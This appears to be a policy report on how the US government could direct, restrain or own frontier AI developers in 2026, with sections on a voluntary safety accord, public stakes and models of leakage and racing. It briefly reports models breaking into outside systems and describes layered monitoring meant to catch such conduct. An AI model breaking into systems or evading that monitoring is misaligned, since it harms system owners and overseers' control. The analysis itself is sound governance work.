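Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). For now, the existing legal definitions remain in place (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order gives the government no new power over any developer. If Congress later adopts the new definition, its wording would help determine which models a future law covers.

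The second document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed, although both supply computing power to the leading developers.

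The companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models. First, they would monitor models during training and use, to catch dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks and biology and to stop models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team would check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

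Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later make the promises law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

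Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording reported in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) supports the objection. The external auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with modest controls could pass if they worked as planned.

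On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Executives might dismiss a second internal team's warnings too. The board committee is the more promising safeguard, at least where directors are willing to overrule managers, and an outside auditor would give directors information that managers might prefer to withhold.

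Basu describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, yet the accord neither pauses development nor limits its speed. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves". Because everyone from Musk to Amodei had to be willing to sign, the accord could include only what the least willing signatory would accept. The accord is weak, but it covers companies that the June letter did not. Officials can also cite it if a developer skips an audit, and a signatory that wants stricter rules can argue that its rivals have already accepted the principle.

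### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

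The announcement gave the task force no new authority over companies. It could still make the government more effective, because agencies had been taking conflicting actions. One part of the Defense Department expelled Anthropic while another reportedly used its model, and the Commerce Department switched off a model that American defenders were using. A single group with access to the president could settle such conflicts before they affect a developer.

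Ferguson's membership may be the most useful for directing developers. His agency enforces antitrust law, which can deter competitors from agreeing to delay their models. If he supported a joint delay, companies would have less reason to fear prosecution. Coordination among the group's members could also hurt a developer that falls out with one of them, because it could lose the support of agencies that would otherwise have defended it.

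### What each episode achieved

The table scores the episodes on the three most directly relevant tests. "Use" means using a model for the government's own work, and "exclusion" means keeping a model from foreign users.

| Episode | Use | Exclusion | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Mixed: the Pentagon rejected Claude, but the NSA reportedly used Mythos | None: Anthropic could still sell abroad | Failed with Anthropic; other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms |
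| June export order | Small gain: earlier access for testers later, but American defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks | Full for two models, but for only 18 days | Moderate: Anthropic changed its safeguards and made four commitments |
| June order on early access | Good for testing if firms agree; no right to operate the model | Up to 30 days' delay, if firms agree | Weak: officials can ask for changes |
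| September accord | None | Little: better controls may prevent some misuse | Weak: six firms accepted general duties |
| Super Intelligence Force | None yet | None yet | None yet; may coordinate agencies |

The June export order scores best, though it lasted the shortest time. The government got a specific change to one product because it could keep that product off the market until officials were satisfied. The accord covers six companies and may last for years, but officials cannot withhold anything from a company that breaks it.

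Officials stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 in one evening, whereas the Pentagon pressed the company for months without getting an unrestricted Claude. This fits the earlier argument that a government's authority over companies is better for stopping something than for obtaining it. But the power to stop something can also help officials obtain things indirectly. Anthropic offered staff, computing power and early access at the end of June, while its models were still off the market. It probably would not have gone as far on surveillance or autonomous weapons, because it held those limits on principle, while the June commitments mostly extended work it was already doing.

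### Whether rivals filled the gap

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors reportedly accepted them, and xAI did so even for classified work. The government could therefore reject Anthropic's limits and still have a model to use.

How much this helped depends on which company stepped in. In mid-August OpenAI's best model was nearly level with Anthropic's, but xAI's was slightly weaker than the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone in China could use. A classified network that ran only xAI's model would have had no lead over Kimi K3. A replacement supplier can therefore satisfy the Pentagon's lawyers without giving the Pentagon a model that is ahead of China's best.

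Americans who lost Fable 5 in the June shutdown could turn to GPT-5.5, whose strongest version was almost as good. If Anthropic had been the only American company at the frontier, officials would have had to take the best AI away from the whole economy to discipline it. Competition from OpenAI made Anthropic easier to punish because officials could shut off Fable 5 with little harm to most users.

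But foreign customers could switch to GPT-5.5 just as easily, because the order restricted only Anthropic. For general work, a company in Shanghai or Moscow that managed to use an American model lost less than a month of progress by switching. Excluding foreigners from Mythos 5 achieved more, because GPT-5.5 was weaker at turning software flaws into working attacks. However, few foreigners had access to Mythos 5 to begin with, and Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to withhold those abilities from everyone.

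OpenAI at first limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios. A wider release would have made the gap even easier to fill. For a few days at the end of June, the government was holding back the newest models of both leading American developers, one by order and the other by request.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a government can restrain several competitors at once. OpenAI may simply have shared officials' worries about cyberattacks. But it had also just seen the Commerce Department shut off a competitor's best models with one letter, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. With Fable 5 off the market, OpenAI also risked losing fewer sales by waiting. The order against one company may therefore have made the other more willing to hold back, and that willingness is much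 harder to secure when all the competitors are free to sell.

The restraint was temporary and partial. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, and Axios reported that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivaled Opus 4.8. The US government could not withdraw the Chinese models by sending a letter to an American company. If it had kept both new models off the market for longer, foreign customers would have had a stronger reason to switch to Chinese ones.

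The balance may be different next time. Anthropic was much further ahead of OpenAI in mid-November than in August. If the government had shut off Anthropic in November, it would have given up far more American capability, and foreign customers would have lost far more by switching to OpenAI. A larger lead makes a ban on the leading company's model more effective, but it also makes the loss of that model harder for officials to accept.

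## Public ownership: legal routes, prices and forecasts of its effect on the lead

The US government could try to end its disputes with a developer by taking ownership of the company. It could buy shares from willing sellers, negotiate a stake with the company, or seize shares and compensate the holders. Anthropic would have cost about $1.5 trillion at the price of its first share sale in November 2026, although control might cost far less. Forecasters disagree about whether a developer would stay ahead of its foreign rivals under government control.

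### Buying, negotiating and seizing

Buying shares on the stock market raises the fewest legal problems, but Congress would have to provide the money, and the price would rise once investors noticed that the government was buying. A negotiated stake can be cheaper because the government can offer something other than cash. The government can also put pressure on the company. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, President Trump called for the dismissal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who then rushed to the White House, and the chipmaker agreed in August 2025 to issue shares to the government.

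The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause lets the government take private property for public use without the owner's consent if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually set at market value. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the government can take almost any kind of property this way, including patents and company shares. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called for the government to seize the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare", which no court would accept as just compensation.

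The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizures in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman that power. Justice Robert Jackson added, in an opinion that later courts have often followed, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the wishes of Congress. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes.

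A president who seized an AI developer without a new law would face the same objection, especially since Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisitioning powers expire in 1953. He could argue that the emergency was graver than a strike, but Truman lost his case during the Korean War. Congress could authorize the seizure, but the debate would warn the developer's employees and investors months in advance.

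### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

Porcaro begins with an imaginary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or seize 51% for $102 million and run the company as majority shareholder. The cheaper plan would fail at Anthropic. Seizing 51% of its ordinary shares would have cost about $760 billion at the offer price and still left the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in control through one special share each (Class F for the founders, Class T for the trust).

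Porcaro therefore considers what would happen if the government seized only the Class F and Class T shares. Neither class has any claim on Anthropic's profits, but together they elect the whole board and decide nearly every shareholder vote. The government would have to pay something, since control of Anthropic is valuable, but Porcaro thinks the price might be well below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking at the time.

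The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, so they could claim compensation only by arguing that the seizure had made those shares less valuable. Porcaro considers this a surprisingly weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. The shareholders would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running.

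Courts normally base compensation on what the owner has lost, not on what the government has gained, so Anthropic's military value to the Pentagon would not count. But private buyers also pay extra for control. If a court set that premium at an illustrative 20% above the offer price, the two stakes would be worth about $300 billion. The founders would probably ask for more.

| Route | Cost at $83 a share | What the government would get |
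|---|---|---|
| Accept 5% as a gift | Nothing, for shares worth $75 billion | A small share of profits, no control |
| Buy half of the ordinary shares | $750 billion | Half of the profits, no control |
| Seize every share | At least $1.5 trillion | All profits and full control |
| Seize only the Class F and Class T shares | Unknown; $300 billion at a 20% premium | Full control, no profits |

Porcaro expects lawsuits and resignations, and warns that judges might be skeptical of such a novel method. Founders could also protect themselves in advance with a clause, like those at many companies, that removes the extra votes from a founder's shares when they change hands. Such a clause could leave the government with no more power than before, unless Congress overrode it.

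The same method would be harder to use against Google DeepMind. The founders and other leaders of its parent company, Alphabet, hold shares with ten votes each, but those shares earn as much as any others, so the government would have to pay their full value. It would also gain control of Alphabet's search engine. OpenAI is more like Anthropic, because the government would need only the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors, not the Foundation's 26% stake.

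### The stakes Washington already holds

The US government has recently become a shareholder in dozens of companies without seizing any of them. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government acquired 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, much of which was grant money it had already promised the company. In July, Fortune (2026) put the government's total investment in corporate stakes at $27 billion. The count was 34 deals at the start of October (Smitson, 2026, *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*) and 40 companies by mid-November (Klaassen, 2026). These totals somewhat overstate what the government owns. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals and options to buy shares later.

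Ownership has not always given the government more control. In some respects, it has less say over Intel's conduct as the largest shareholder than it had as a donor. Fortune reported that, under the Intel deal, the government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to take a share of the profits.

At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government has a "golden share", which earns nothing but lets it veto some business decisions. The administration used it to block the company's plan to pause steelmaking in Granite City, Illinois, while still paying the workers. A golden share in a frontier developer could let officials block a sale to foreigners or the release of a dangerous model. That would help with exclusion and direction much more than an Intel-style stake.

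The law on these deals is unsettled. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, call the administration's interventions "unusual and occasionally illegal". Peter Harrell, quoted by the LPE Project, believes existing law gives the government at least an arguable right to take stakes far more often than it used to.

### Proposals for a public share in AI

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Later that month he was still presenting the idea as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). According to the Cato Institute (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the largest AI companies. *Trump eyes public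 stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such a share.

In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Moon (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds. At the $850 billion valuation Stan cites, OpenAI's 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion.

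A 5% stake would not by itself help the government pass any of the five tests. It might make the government less willing to use its other powers, because an order that stopped a company from selling its best model would reduce the value of the public's shares.

### A scenario in which control destroys the lead

jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, has described how a government could take control of a leading company and ruin it in the process. The scenario is a thought experiment. jhallard invented its events, starting from the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic, and claims only that the mechanisms are real.

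The argument rests on the idea that a leading developer benefits from several self-reinforcing cycles. The best model attracts the most users, and their conversations help train the next model. More users bring in more revenue, which makes it easier to raise money for chips and staff. Because most of a developer's daily work is programming, a better coding model helps its own engineers build the next one faster. jhallard fears that government pressure could reverse all these cycles.

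In the scenario, the government first uses a priority order to get an existing model on its own terms. Once rivals have overtaken that model, the government demands the newest one. The company supplies it without the disputed contract terms, but the model refuses to help with automated killing or to sort what look like intercepted emails. Its refusals come from its training, so officials can't remove them by switching off a filter.

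The government then demands a version without the refusals. The company objects that it has no such product, loses the legal fight and retrains the model, which takes twice as long as usual because employees have stopped working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Within a month three or four senior people leave, probably safety researchers, who have strong convictions and can afford to give up their shares. The company has to reorganize their teams, and work slows on much more than the government's project.

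Investors now worry that the government could requisition the company's technology. They had valued the company at about 25 times its revenue because they expected rapid progress. As its valuation falls, it struggles to raise the billions of dollars it has promised to spend on computing power. The government provides loans and guarantees, partly to protect the cloud providers that depend on the company, and takes board seats in return. Secret government work requires security clearances, which divide the staff. Employees who joined for the money leave, and customers switch to better models. The government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

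### How the scenario compares with 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began much as the scenario does, but investors did not abandon the company. Its annualized revenue passed $47 billion in the months after February, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, and its share sale in November was the largest on record. jhallard assumes that the government eventually gets past any legal obstacle, but on August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

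The events of 2026 therefore didn't test forced retraining, the step that sets off the resignations in the scenario. They do show that a fast-growing company can fight publicly with the government without scaring off investors. They also give some support to the idea that researchers leave on principle. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Ackerman, 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). But Coxon objected to the company's own conduct, and Anthropic was back in first place on Epoch AI's index about two months later.

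Intel's experience also suggests that government ownership can attract investors. Mark Malek, whose firm owns Intel shares, told Fortune (2026) that the government's investment had "really turned it around". But his firm had not bought more shares, because it did not know what would happen if the government withdrew. Intel needed rescuing, so its experience is weak evidence of how government ownership would affect a leading AI developer that can already raise money privately.

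The scenario also assumes that no leading developer will do what the government wants, and jhallard acknowledges that it fails without that assumption. But Anthropic's rivals reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and a government that can buy a nearly equal model from one company has little reason to take over another that refuses.

Even if the scenario came true, the country would lose less of its lead than the company would. If the government had seized Anthropic in mid-November 2026 and Anthropic had then worked at half speed for a year, it would have lost six months of a lead over China that was probably six to nine months. OpenAI would still have had about half of the American lead, provided its own staff and investors did not panic. The government would then have owned a developer with little or no lead over China, and would have had to ask a private company for the best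 model.

jhallard thinks this danger may fade as developers automate their own research. A government can't easily coerce a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but it has decades of experience with defense contractors, and a company run by 15 executives with largely automated research would resemble one. The government might therefore gain control at a much lower cost by waiting, though nobody knows how quickly the top researchers will become replaceable.

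### Two forecasts from 2024

In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would create a single national AI project. He expected it to be under way "by late 26/27/28", with a few hundred researchers in a secure location and trillions of dollars from Congress. He thought officials would act once they agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, was close. A frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies might persuade them.

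Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to own the companies. The government might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and they might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. He argued that no private company could protect its model weights from the full effort of China's intelligence services, that elected governments should command such a powerful weapon, and that competing companies would struggle to agree to give up part of their lead for safety.

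*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The report says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers, but warns that a secure national project would be hard to set up.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecast against events up to May 2026. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a national project. Chip export controls had loosened, although Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security. An executive order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, used the language of the Manhattan Project but only directed national laboratories to use AI in scientific research. In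 September 2026 six companies signed a common safety accord but remained competitors.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs through the end of 2028, and he predicted that the government would be slow. He noted that Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but the United States did not begin a full-scale bomb program until December 1941.

The main alternative forecast was soft nationalization. Its proponents expected the government to adopt one policy measure after another as it grew more worried about national security, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. Full ownership would be expensive, would provoke lawsuits from some of the world's largest companies and would end the competition that many officials credit for America's lead. Google's and Meta's AI work would also be difficult to separate from the rest of their businesses because it is now part of their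 main products.

The measures these forecasters listed included early access for government testers, restrictions on foreign customers, official approval of who receives a model, government seats on company boards and licenses for large training runs. In 2026 the government obtained early access by agreement, restricted foreign customers for 18 days and approved the organizations that got Mythos 5 back. It did not put directors on the leading developers' boards or require licenses for training. Soft nationalization has therefore been the more accurate forecast so far, but it was also the safer one, because almost any new government influence over a developer would count as evidence for it.

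### One merged project or several

A single project would be easier for the state to direct than three companies, but it might not be faster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, found the effect on the race with China unclear. One project could pool all the developers' computing power, and a larger lead would give it more time to pause for safety. But it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Politicians who had founded a project to beat China might also refuse to pause it, even with a large lead.

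A merger's effect on the US lead depends on how long it disrupts work and how China responds. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger halves the US developers' speed for six months and then makes them 20% faster than before. If China keeps its old pace, the United States loses three months of its lead and needs another 15 to regain them. If China works 10% faster from the start, the United States loses 3.6 months and needs another three years to regain them. A lead of six to nine months could absorb either loss, but a disruption lasting more than a year could eliminate it.

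A merger would also leave the country without a second developer to fall back on, which matters because, as jhallard writes, a developer's success depends heavily on luck. OpenAI bet early on reasoning models and still benefits in mathematics and science, while Meta hired top researchers at enormous cost and did not catch up. Several developers can try different ideas at once, whereas managers of a single project might reject the one that would have worked. A merger would also give spies fewer targets, but the merged project would be a more valuable target.

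Forethought mainly objects that a merger would concentrate power. Competing developers have the knowledge to expose one another's misconduct, and they must sell good models widely to stay in business. A single project would have no rivals to expose its misconduct or compete for its customers. The government could require it to sell access and submit to outside checks, but officials can drop such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Largely for this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but insists that nobody should be confident either way.

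Aschenbrenner trusts the state more. He argues that American constitutional checks have lasted for more than two centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. This is a good argument for public authority over developers, but it does not show that the government should merge them, because officials could inspect and restrain three separate companies under the same constitutional checks, and the companies' rivalry would remain as a further safeguard.

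### The case against any state stake

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes even a partial government stake. In June 2026 he argued that officials would choose which companies and technical methods to support, and that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of regulating airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had so much influence over his agency that the only effective remedy was to abolish it, and he helped abolish it.

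Thierer's most serious worry is that if the government can use a golden share to keep a steel plant open, it could use a stake in an AI company to influence what its models tell people. This influence could be harder to notice than a halt in steel production, because people who use a model might never notice a slight change in how it describes a president.

Thierer is less convincing when he treats small stakes and full ownership as versions of the same thing. Golden shares and passive investments give officials very different powers, and a 5% gift of ordinary shares would be closer to the government's passive stake in Intel than to its golden share in U.S. Steel. A ban on stakes would not keep politics out of AI either, since the Pentagon and the Commerce Department put heavy pressure on Anthropic in 2026 without owning any of it.

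He is more convincing when he suggests broad-based taxes as an alternative. Trump's stated aim in June was to let Americans share in AI profits, and a tax could do that without giving officials a vote in any company or a reason to protect its share price. It could also raise money from every developer, including any that refused to hand over shares.

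## Models of how rivalry between companies affects leakage

Whether merging the American developers would protect their lead from foreign spies depends on how likely a leak is, how much the thief gains from it and how fast the developers move in the meantime. Economists and AI researchers have modeled parts of this problem, mostly to study safety rather than leaks. The probabilities, costs and firms in the worked examples below are invented to show the arithmetic.

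### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose n firms hold the same secret, such as a cheaper way to train models, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year. If their risks are independent, the chance that all of them keep the secret is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one leaks it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each firm's annual chance of a leak (p) is 10%, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 10% with one firm, 27% with three and 41% with five. Extra years raise the chance in the same way as extra firms. Over three years, it is 27% with one firm and 61% with three.

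*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about cooperation between government AI institutes, also argues that each additional holder of information makes a leak more likely. Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that companies can come to hold the same secret when staff change employers. Competition for staff therefore tends to raise n, the number of holders.

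Real firms are unlikely to be equally careful. If three firms have a 2%, 5% and 20% risk of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Eliminating the most careful firm's risk would lower that only to 24%, but halving the least careful firm's risk would lower it to 16%. A government with a limited security budget should therefore start with the least careful firm that holds the secret.

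The number of firms is a rough measure of leakage risk, because much of the risk comes from the people who know the secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 ways to obtain a developer's unpublished methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND. Unpublished methods are harder to guard than model weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers. Experts consulted for the study thought that even weak adversaries could exploit human sources. A merged project with 600 people who know a secret might leak it as easily as three firms with 200 such people each.

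### Different secrets and linked risks

If the three firms hold different secrets, the chance that something leaks is still 27%, but each secret has only a 10% chance of getting out, so what a thief gains depends on which firm leaks. The thief has a 0.1% chance of collecting all three secrets in the same year.

The formula also changes if the firms' risks are linked. Developers may rent computers from the same cloud provider or use the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw exposes all three firms, and each firm has enough separate risk to bring its total to 10%. The chance of at least one leak is then 19%, compared with 27% if the risks were independent. If the firms always leaked together, it would be 10% regardless of how many there were. For a given p, linked risks make it less likely that any firm leaks, but a leak is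 more likely to expose several firms at once.

One firm's defenses can also affect another's risk, because attackers choose whom to attack. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of spending by attackers and defenders, suggests that a firm's private defenses may only divert attackers to other firms. Firms then spend too much on these defenses and too little on shared detection, which would let a warning at one firm protect the others. If every warning protected every firm, attackers would gain no advantage from having more targets.

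But sending spies elsewhere can still help the country if they end up at a firm with less to steal.

### What a leak from a weaker firm costs

In the invented country with three developers, firm A leads, B is 2 months behind it, C is 3 months behind, and the foreign firm F is 7 months behind. Suppose F can now copy C's work with a delay of one month. F will then be 3 + 1 = 4 months behind A, so the national lead falls from 7 months to 4, even though nothing leaked from A, which may have had excellent security.

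A firm that copies a rival g months behind the leader, with a delay of d months, ends up g + d months behind the leader. A leak does no harm if that sum is larger than the copier's existing lag. If C were 6 months behind A, F would gain nothing by copying C.

The next table assumes that each firm has an independent 10% chance of leaking during the year, and that F always copies with a month's delay. If several firms leak, F copies the best one.

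| What happens | Chance | National lead afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A leaks | 10% | 1 month |
| B leaks, but A does not | 9% | 3 months |
| Only C leaks | 8.1% | 4 months |
| Nobody leaks | 72.9% | 7 months |

The expected lead is 5.8 months, compared with 6.4 months if A were the only firm. B and C nearly triple the chance of a leak but shorten the expected lead by only another 0.6 months, because their work is less valuable than A's.

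How long the damage lasts depends on what F copies. If F gets only C's weights, its own research reaches the same level three months later, and by then A is seven months ahead again. If F learns C's training methods and can use them, the lead stays at four months as long as everyone moves at the same speed. Stolen weights could also have a lasting effect if F used the model to speed up its research.

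### Why a firm spends too little on security

A company has good reason to guard its secrets, since a competitor could use them to take its customers. But it pays for all of its security and bears only part of the loss from a leak. Economists call the rest of the loss, which falls on others, an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities from cyberattacks and cyber theft may lead even rational private companies to underinvest in security.

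Suppose a leak would cost a developer $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion. A security program costing $200 million a year would cut the annual chance of a leak from 10% to 5%. The developer would reject the program because it would save the developer only an expected $50 million a year. The program would save the country as a whole an expected $500 million a year, for a net gain of $300 million.

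Rivalry weakens a firm's incentive to protect its secrets in two ways. First, if other firms hold the same secret, one firm's precautions are wasted whenever another firm leaks it. Suppose each firm independently has a 10% risk of leaking the secret. A firm that lowers its own risk to 5% lowers the total risk by 5 percentage points if it alone holds the secret, but by only about 4 if two other firms hold it and 3.3 if four do. Second, security slows research, which can shrink a firm's lead over its rivals. For example, dividing a project into compartments, so that each employee knows only part of it, leaves fewer people able to help with any one problem. If strict security slows firm A by 10% for a year, A falls back by 1.2 months, and a 2-month lead over firm B shrinks to 0.8 months.

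If strict security slowed all three firms by 10%, they would keep their order, but the national lead would shrink by 1.2 months, the same as the expected loss from leaks in the table above. Such measures would be worth taking only if the risk were higher than 10% per firm or the slowdown were smaller. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, basic security imposes little burden, while protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Some of that protection may be impossible without the government's help.

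In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner complained that the leading developers compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than defense projects. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) thought foreign states would probably steal the weights of frontier models unless the government helped with security or required it. Both are judgments about companies' incentives and defenses, and are better tested against the record of actual leaks.

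Companies may also discover too late that they have spent too little on security. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people played AI developers and governments. Theft of weights or secrets was among the most common events, and players who had neglected security often learned of a theft only near the end of the game. The games show what informed players expect, but they don't measure how often thefts happen.

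One remedy is a common standard, which stops a careful firm from losing ground to a careless one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Officials and industry groups had set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. For AI, it rated government-enforced standards as the most protective option and the most expensive for companies. Voluntary cooperation would be the cheapest, but the least careful firm could stay out.

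### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of how competition leads to carelessness, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

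A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means ability matters more than risk-taking.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

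s = µ/(en)

or s = 1 if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for an illustrative case with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
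|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are completely unknown or completely public, unless the teams would be fully safe anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is high. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

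This model applies to leaks only by analogy, with s standing for security instead of safety, but the analogy is reasonable because both kinds of precaution slow research. In the model, only the winner's carelessness matters, whereas a team that is losing the race can still leak its secrets, so the reassuring result for a high µ doesn't apply to security. A disaster in the model also destroys everything the winner hoped to gain, while a developer whose methods leak to China keeps most of its customers. If anything, companies should be more willing to cut security than the model implies they would be to cut safety.

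Not all the remedies for reckless racing would also reduce leakage. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging. Sharing technology might make American developers less reckless, but more of them would then hold the same secrets and could leak them.

### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Security would presumably suffer too if it competes for the same money and staff. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the paper also finds that a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its rivals to slow down.

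Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one company can do. Each of N developers chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all of them share, and each developer counts only 1/N of the risk it adds. Gan calculates how far a month's delay must reduce the total risk before a racing developer will accept it:

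Nr + κ(N − 1)π

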